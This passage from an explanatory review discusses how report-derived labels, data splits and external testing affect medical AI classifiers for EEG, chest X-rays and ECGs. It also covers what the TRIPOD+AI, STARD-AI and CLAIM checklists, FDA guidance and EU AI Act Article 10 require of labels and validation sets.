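Western and colleagues suspect the cause is that one report covers all the recordings from a session, so some recordings labelled "abnormal" look normal. This probably isn't the whole explanation. When a training set has equal numbers of each label, mixing normal-looking recordings into the abnormal class makes an ideal network less confident, but it doesn't move the point at which "abnormal" becomes the more likely label. The choice of recordings changed along with the labels, which may also have contributed.

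Whatever the cause, the network still ranked the recordings well, so a lower threshold would probably recover much of the lost sensitivity but reduce specificity somewhat. A developer could have found that threshold using a modest validation set of checked recordings, but might never have noticed the problem if all the labels were automatic.

Kiessner, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2023), in *An extended clinical EEG dataset with 15,300 automatically labelled recordings*, report a more favourable result from the same hospital. They trained four networks on a balanced set of 8,879 automatically labelled recordings. This gave higher accuracy than training on the checked set when the networks were tested on automatically labelled recordings, and some of the networks also improved on checked recordings. The improvement on checked recordings is more convincing, because the other could partly come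 from the networks learning the automatic labeller's systematic errors.

Every recording in these two studies came from Temple, so neither tested a classifier on recordings from another hospital. *The NMT Scalp EEG Dataset* introduced a second public collection, on which several networks scored slightly lower than on Temple's. But that comparison involved training networks on the new collection, only about 15% of which was abnormal, so the lower scores don't measure how well a network trained at Temple would do elsewhere.

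### Chest X-rays

For chest X-rays, the clearest controlled evidence is still Zech and colleagues' 2018 experiment with unequal pneumonia rates, described earlier. It suggests that performance may drop at other hospitals because the network has learned to use the hospital as a clue, which can happen even when every label is correct. This is a fourth possible reason for the drop, or perhaps a version of the first.

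Language models now supply cleaner labels than the software of that period, as in Kreutzer and colleagues' 2025 study of bone X-rays, but the benefit at other hospitals may be small. In the colon study, reading the reports perfectly would have raised F1 by about one point, both at the home hospital and elsewhere. The gain could be larger for chest X-rays, where two radiologists rejected close to half of a sample of the older software's labels. Cleaner labels don't correct for an unfamiliar scanner or a different mix of patients.

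### Where performance held

Several of the classifiers that kept most of their performance at other hospitals had a few conditions in common. Only the first of these conditions is supported by a comparison that changed nothing but the labels and included external tests.

| Condition | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The labeller reads reports fairly accurately | Colon networks trained on software or hand labels did about equally well on outside images | Controlled comparison, though both sets of labels came from reports |
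| Training cases are numerous and come from many places | The New York lymph-node network lost less than the one trained on 270 slides; the ECG network learned from 811 municipalities | Association, because the number of cases, patients and labels all changed together |
| Experts agree on what counts as the finding | Bundle branch blocks held up in Germany and AV block did not | Association across six findings, with atrial fibrillation as an exception |
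| The threshold suits the new setting | Automatic EEG labels left the AUC intact but lowered sensitivity; outside prostate slides mainly lowered specificity | Direct comparisons demonstrate the problem, but neither study tested a new threshold |

The second condition is plausible, and developers cite it most readily. But the German ECG result can't establish it, because nobody trained a similar network on recordings from one clinic and tested it in Germany too. A fair test would keep the number of training cases and the labelling procedure fixed and vary only the number of training hospitals.

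For the three explanations at the start of this section, the useful designs are fairly simple:

- To isolate equipment, record the same patients or slides on two machines, as Campanella and colleagues did.
- To isolate the reference standard, score one set of predictions against two sets of labels for the same cases. Sangha and colleagues came close, but used different recordings for the two sets.
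- To isolate learned label errors, train the same network twice on the same cases, once with weak labels and once with expert labels, and test both versions elsewhere against expert labels.

The third design is the most expensive because experts have to label training data that the developer hoped to label cheaply. They can label just a subset, provided both versions train on it. If the version trained on weak labels loses more performance at the new hospital than the version trained on expert labels, the weak labels are a likely cause. If both lose the same amount, the developer should look at the patients, the equipment and the new hospital's labels.

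### Why one external test isn't enough

A good result at one outside hospital is weaker evidence about the next than it may seem. Suppose a classifier's true AUC varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference between two hospitals chosen at random then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.03, or about 0.042. A developer who knew the exact AUC at one hospital and nothing else could still be wrong about the AUC at the other by 0.08 in either direction. Testing more patients at the first hospital wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

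A classifier's performance can also change over time within one hospital or network. Ribeiro and colleagues repeated their analysis with the data split at random, by patient and by date. Only the split by date made a significant difference, which they attribute to changes in how the telehealth centre operated. The way doctors produce the labels can change too. In April 2018, after the period those recordings cover, the telehealth network began showing the ECG program's measurements to the cardiologists writing the reports. Later reports may therefore follow the program more closely than earlier ones, even if the patients are the same. The three-point fall in New York suggests that a new scanner can also lower performance suddenly.

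The Minas Gerais telehealth network has since tested a newer classifier, which identifies normal ECGs, on incoming patients. The classifier learned from 2.9 million recordings labelled by the network's cardiologists. It then processed 10,369 new recordings in the live system, while the cardiologists reading them couldn't see its output. Its AUC was 0.918, compared with 0.933 on 8,933 stored recordings. The stored set contained only recordings on which at least two cardiologists had agreed, which probably made it easier to classify, so the small drop doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier got worse. Because the test took place in the same network, it doesn't show how the classifier would perform in another health system.

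It was important that the cardiologists did not see the classifier's output. If doctors see the output before they write their reports, and the hospital then uses those reports as the reference standard, any classifier errors the doctors repeat will be scored as correct.

These are reasons for each hospital to test a classifier on its own patients before using it, and to repeat the test afterwards. Each test can be small if it is repeated. Suppose a hospital tests the classifier on 50 patients with the disease in each round and investigates if it misses ten or more. If the true sensitivity is still 90%, each round has about a 2% chance of a false alarm. If sensitivity has fallen to 80%, one round has a 56% chance of detecting the fall, and three rounds have a 91% chance.

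The main objection to local testing is the amount of expert labeling it requires. At a prevalence of 5%, finding 50 diseased patients means having experts label about 1,000 random cases per round, which many small hospitals couldn't manage. Experts could review a larger share of the cases that the classifier or the report marks as positive, with weights to correct for the selection. Hospitals that share a scanner model and a reporting system could also pool their results, although pooling might hide a problem at one of them. Where local testing is this limited, an external test before purchase is still useful because it can at least reveal a classifier that fails badly outside the hospitals where it was trained.

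## What do reporting guidelines and regulators require of labels and splits?

A hospital that can't test a classifier on its own patients has to rely on the developer's account of it. Three checklists for journal articles, along with US and EU regulators, influence what that account contains. The checklists only list what authors should disclose about their work. Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets a legal standard for the data itself, but it won't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

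### Three checklists for authors

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 main items for reporting studies that develop or test a model for predicting a diagnosis or a future outcome. Under these items, authors should describe the sources of their development and evaluation data separately and explain how they determined the outcome, which for a classifier means the label. If determining the outcome required subjective judgement, they should give the assessors' qualifications. They should also explain how they divided the data, tuned the model and chose any threshold.

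The glossary adds that no patient should appear in both the training and evaluation data, and that the evaluation data should not be used to tune or select the model. But Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist doesn't prescribe how to develop a model and isn't a tool for judging quality, for which they refer readers to PROBAST. A study with very poor labels can therefore comply fully with the checklist by describing them.

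*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) covers studies that compare a test's answers with a reference standard. Authors should state who annotated the dataset, how experienced the annotators were, and whether they annotated it during ordinary care or afterwards. They should also justify the reference standard and state whether the people who set it could see the classifier's output. This last item would reveal cases where doctors saw the output before writing the reports that later served as the reference standard.

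In one research team's completed form, *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the answer to the question about annotators is "Methods; Data collection and labeling; paragraph 2", and the entry for sample size is blank. The form helps a reviewer find the relevant paragraph, but someone still has to judge whether that paragraph is adequate.

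CLAIM, the checklist for medical imaging, has the most detailed items on labels. Under the 2024 update by Tejani and colleagues, authors should describe how they obtained the reference standard, why they chose it and what errors it may contain. They should give the number and qualifications of the annotators and explain how they measured or resolved disagreements. Under item 17, they should describe the test set's annotation in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, including whether software extracted any labels from reports or health records. Other items cover how authors divided the data, including whether they split them by patient or only by image, and how they selected the final model.

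*Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* reviewed 16 guidelines and found that 13 call for authors to define the reference standard or describe the annotation process. A few also recommend an annotation method. RIDGE, for example, recommends using multiple experts and describing how they resolved disagreements.

### US guidance

The FDA's main document on the subject is the guidance that reserves the word "validation" for confirming that a finished product works. It recommends what manufacturers should include when they apply to market a device with AI software. The FDA issued it in January 2025 as a draft marked "Not for implementation", and it was still a draft in July 2026. Even a final version would not be binding, but manufacturers have a reason to follow it because the FDA reviews their applications.

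The FDA issued the final version of a narrower guidance document on August 18, 2025, according to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025). It covers plans for changing an AI device after it goes on sale, which could include retraining it on new cases.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, applies to the training, validation and testing sets of "high-risk" AI systems. Developers must have suitable practices for managing the data, covering its origin, its labelling and any assumptions about what it is supposed to measure. A central assumption behind report labels is that a finding the report doesn't mention is absent. In the London brain scans, this assumption would have been wrong for many of the haemorrhages.

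The data sets must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors in view of the system's purpose. The European Commission's summary shortens this to "free of errors", a standard that hardly any medical dataset could meet, but the summary isn't legally binding. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, a law firm's copy of a passage from the Act's preamble, counts labels as part of the data by including the phrase "including the labels" in the same requirement. The preamble helps courts interpret the Act but doesn't create duties of its own.

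It isn't clear how many errors this standard allows. Suppose a developer could afford 200 expert labels for validation but uses report labels instead. One could argue that the validation set isn't as free of errors as possible. The developer could reply that Article 10 lets data sets meet the standard in combination, and that the expert-labelled test set makes up for the weaker validation set.

The Act's definitions leave a similar gap. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, validation data is used for tuning and may be a fixed or variable part of the training set, which seems to allow cross-validation. Testing data provides an "independent evaluation" before the system goes on sale, but the definition doesn't specify what the evaluation must be independent of. Even if the test set contains only new patients, its label errors are not independent of those in the training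 set if the same software labelled both.

Technical standards would normally settle such questions, because the law presumes that a developer who follows an official EU standard complies with the matching requirement. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by the time of the update. The rest were still in development.

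#### When the article will apply

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but many of its rules start later. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 8, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. For AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, the start moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The text on EUR-Lex lists the two medical device regulations among those laws. Those regulations continue to apply in the meantime.

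The data requirements may also shrink before they take effect. The Commission can now limit AI Act duties that overlap with a product's own safety law, where that law gives equivalent protection. So far, though, the amendment has left the core of Article 10 unchanged. In the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real. Raposo considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and would have preferred deeper cuts.

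| Document | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | None, unless a journal requires it | Final since April 2024; replaces the 2015 version |
| STARD-AI | None, unless a journal requires it | Final since September 2025 |
| CLAIM | None, unless a journal requires it | Current version from 2024 |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Non-binding | Draft from January 2025, still a draft in July 2026 |
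| FDA guidance on planned changes | Non-binding | Final since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Binding | Applies to high-risk medical devices from August 2, 2028 |

### An invented study

Suppose a team has one chest X-ray from each of 20,000 patients and wants to detect pneumothorax. Software extracts labels from the radiology reports for 17,500 training cases and 2,000 validation cases. For the test set, three radiologists label the other 500 X-rays from the images, with disagreements adjudicated. The team trains 30 networks, keeps the one with the highest AUC on the validation set, and uses the same set to choose its threshold.

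The test result will be valid, but the team may have picked the network that best reproduces the software's mistakes and discarded a better one. The table shows how the team could truthfully answer some of the checklist items.

| Item | Possible answer | Does it expose the weakness? |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI 12c: model building and tuning | We chose the network with the highest validation AUC | No |
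| TRIPOD+AI 15: thresholds | We set the threshold for 90% sensitivity on the validation set | No |
| TRIPOD+AI 21: cases in each analysis | 2,000 validation patients, 160 with pneumothorax | No |
| CLAIM 17: annotation of the test set | Three radiologists read the images, with adjudication | No |
| CLAIM 20: separation of the sets | By patient | No |
| CLAIM 26: choice of final model | Highest validation AUC | No |
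| STARD-AI 17b: blinding | The radiologists didn't see the classifier's output | No |
| STARD-AI 12: who annotated the dataset | Software labelled 19,500 cases and radiologists labelled 500 | Yes, if the answer covers every set |
| TRIPOD+AI 16: differences between development and evaluation data | The development labels came from reports and the test labels from images | Yes |

None of the three checklists has an item specifically about the labels in the validation set. CLAIM's general items on the reference standard could cover them, but many authors will take "reference standard" to mean only the test labels. Item 26 covers the "method and metrics" of model selection, and an author can satisfy it by writing "highest validation AUC" without describing the validation labels.

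Suppose the team also uses report labels for the test set to save money. This makes the study worse, but the answer to TRIPOD+AI's item 16 no longer reveals a problem, because the labels have the same source throughout. The answer to CLAIM's item 17 does, because the team must now disclose that software extracted the test labels from reports. A reader needs the answers to both items to detect the problem in both versions of the study.

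Even full disclosure may not reveal how much harm the labels did. The team could meet CLAIM's requirement to discuss errors in the reference standard by writing that report labels are sometimes wrong. A small table with a row for each set would be more useful, because readers could easily see the weakness of the validation set. Each row would give the number of patients, who or what labelled them, whether the labels came from the image or the report, and which decisions the team based on that set.

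If the classifier became a high-risk medical device in the EU, Article 10 of the AI Act would cover its validation labels directly. The article governs how developers manage their data but doesn't require them to publish the details, so a hospital might still not find them in the journal paper.

### How often do authors comply?

Many studies don't describe their splits well enough for a reader to tell what the reported score measures. *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies*, which covers neural networks for diagnosing cancer from scans, found that half of the studies documented two or fewer sets. In those studies, the published result may have come from the validation set or even the training set.

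The largest review of compliance is *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025), which pooled item-by-item ratings of 421 studies from earlier reviews. The median study reported 68% of the items that applied to it. At least half of the studies didn't explain how they chose their sample size, and at least half didn't describe the patients in each set.

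Studies reported the items on the reference standard more often, with more than half reporting each one where it applied. But the review counted partly reported items as reported, so a paper could get credit for naming its annotators without giving their qualifications. The review also used the 2020 version of CLAIM, in which item 17 covered annotation tools rather than the test set. The results therefore don't show how often authors state who labelled the test cases.

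Later papers were more likely to state whether they had split their data by patient or only by image, but less likely to justify the reference standard or report how much annotators disagreed, perhaps because more researchers were reusing public collections with ready-made labels. These correlations were weak to moderate. The ratings for patient separation are also hard to interpret, because the reviewers had marked that item "not applicable" in at least half of the papers, although it applies to any study that splits its data.

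Newer work has some of the same gaps. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a 2026 review of systems for detecting disease around dental implants, found an average CLAIM compliance of 73.3%. None of the studies had an external test or described its patients separately for each set, and only one justified its sample size.

Scores like these are a poor measure of a result's reliability. CLAIM has 44 items, so a study that doesn't disclose the source of its test labels loses only about two percentage points if each item counts equally. Tejani and colleagues note that they didn't design the checklist for scoring.

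Authors' claims to have followed a checklist also need checking. The European Society of Radiology's summary *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* describes a review of papers that claimed to follow CLAIM. In 70 of them (59%), the authors gave no evidence for the claim. When the reviewers checked claims item by item, they found valid claims on 57% to 93% of the items, with an average of 81%.
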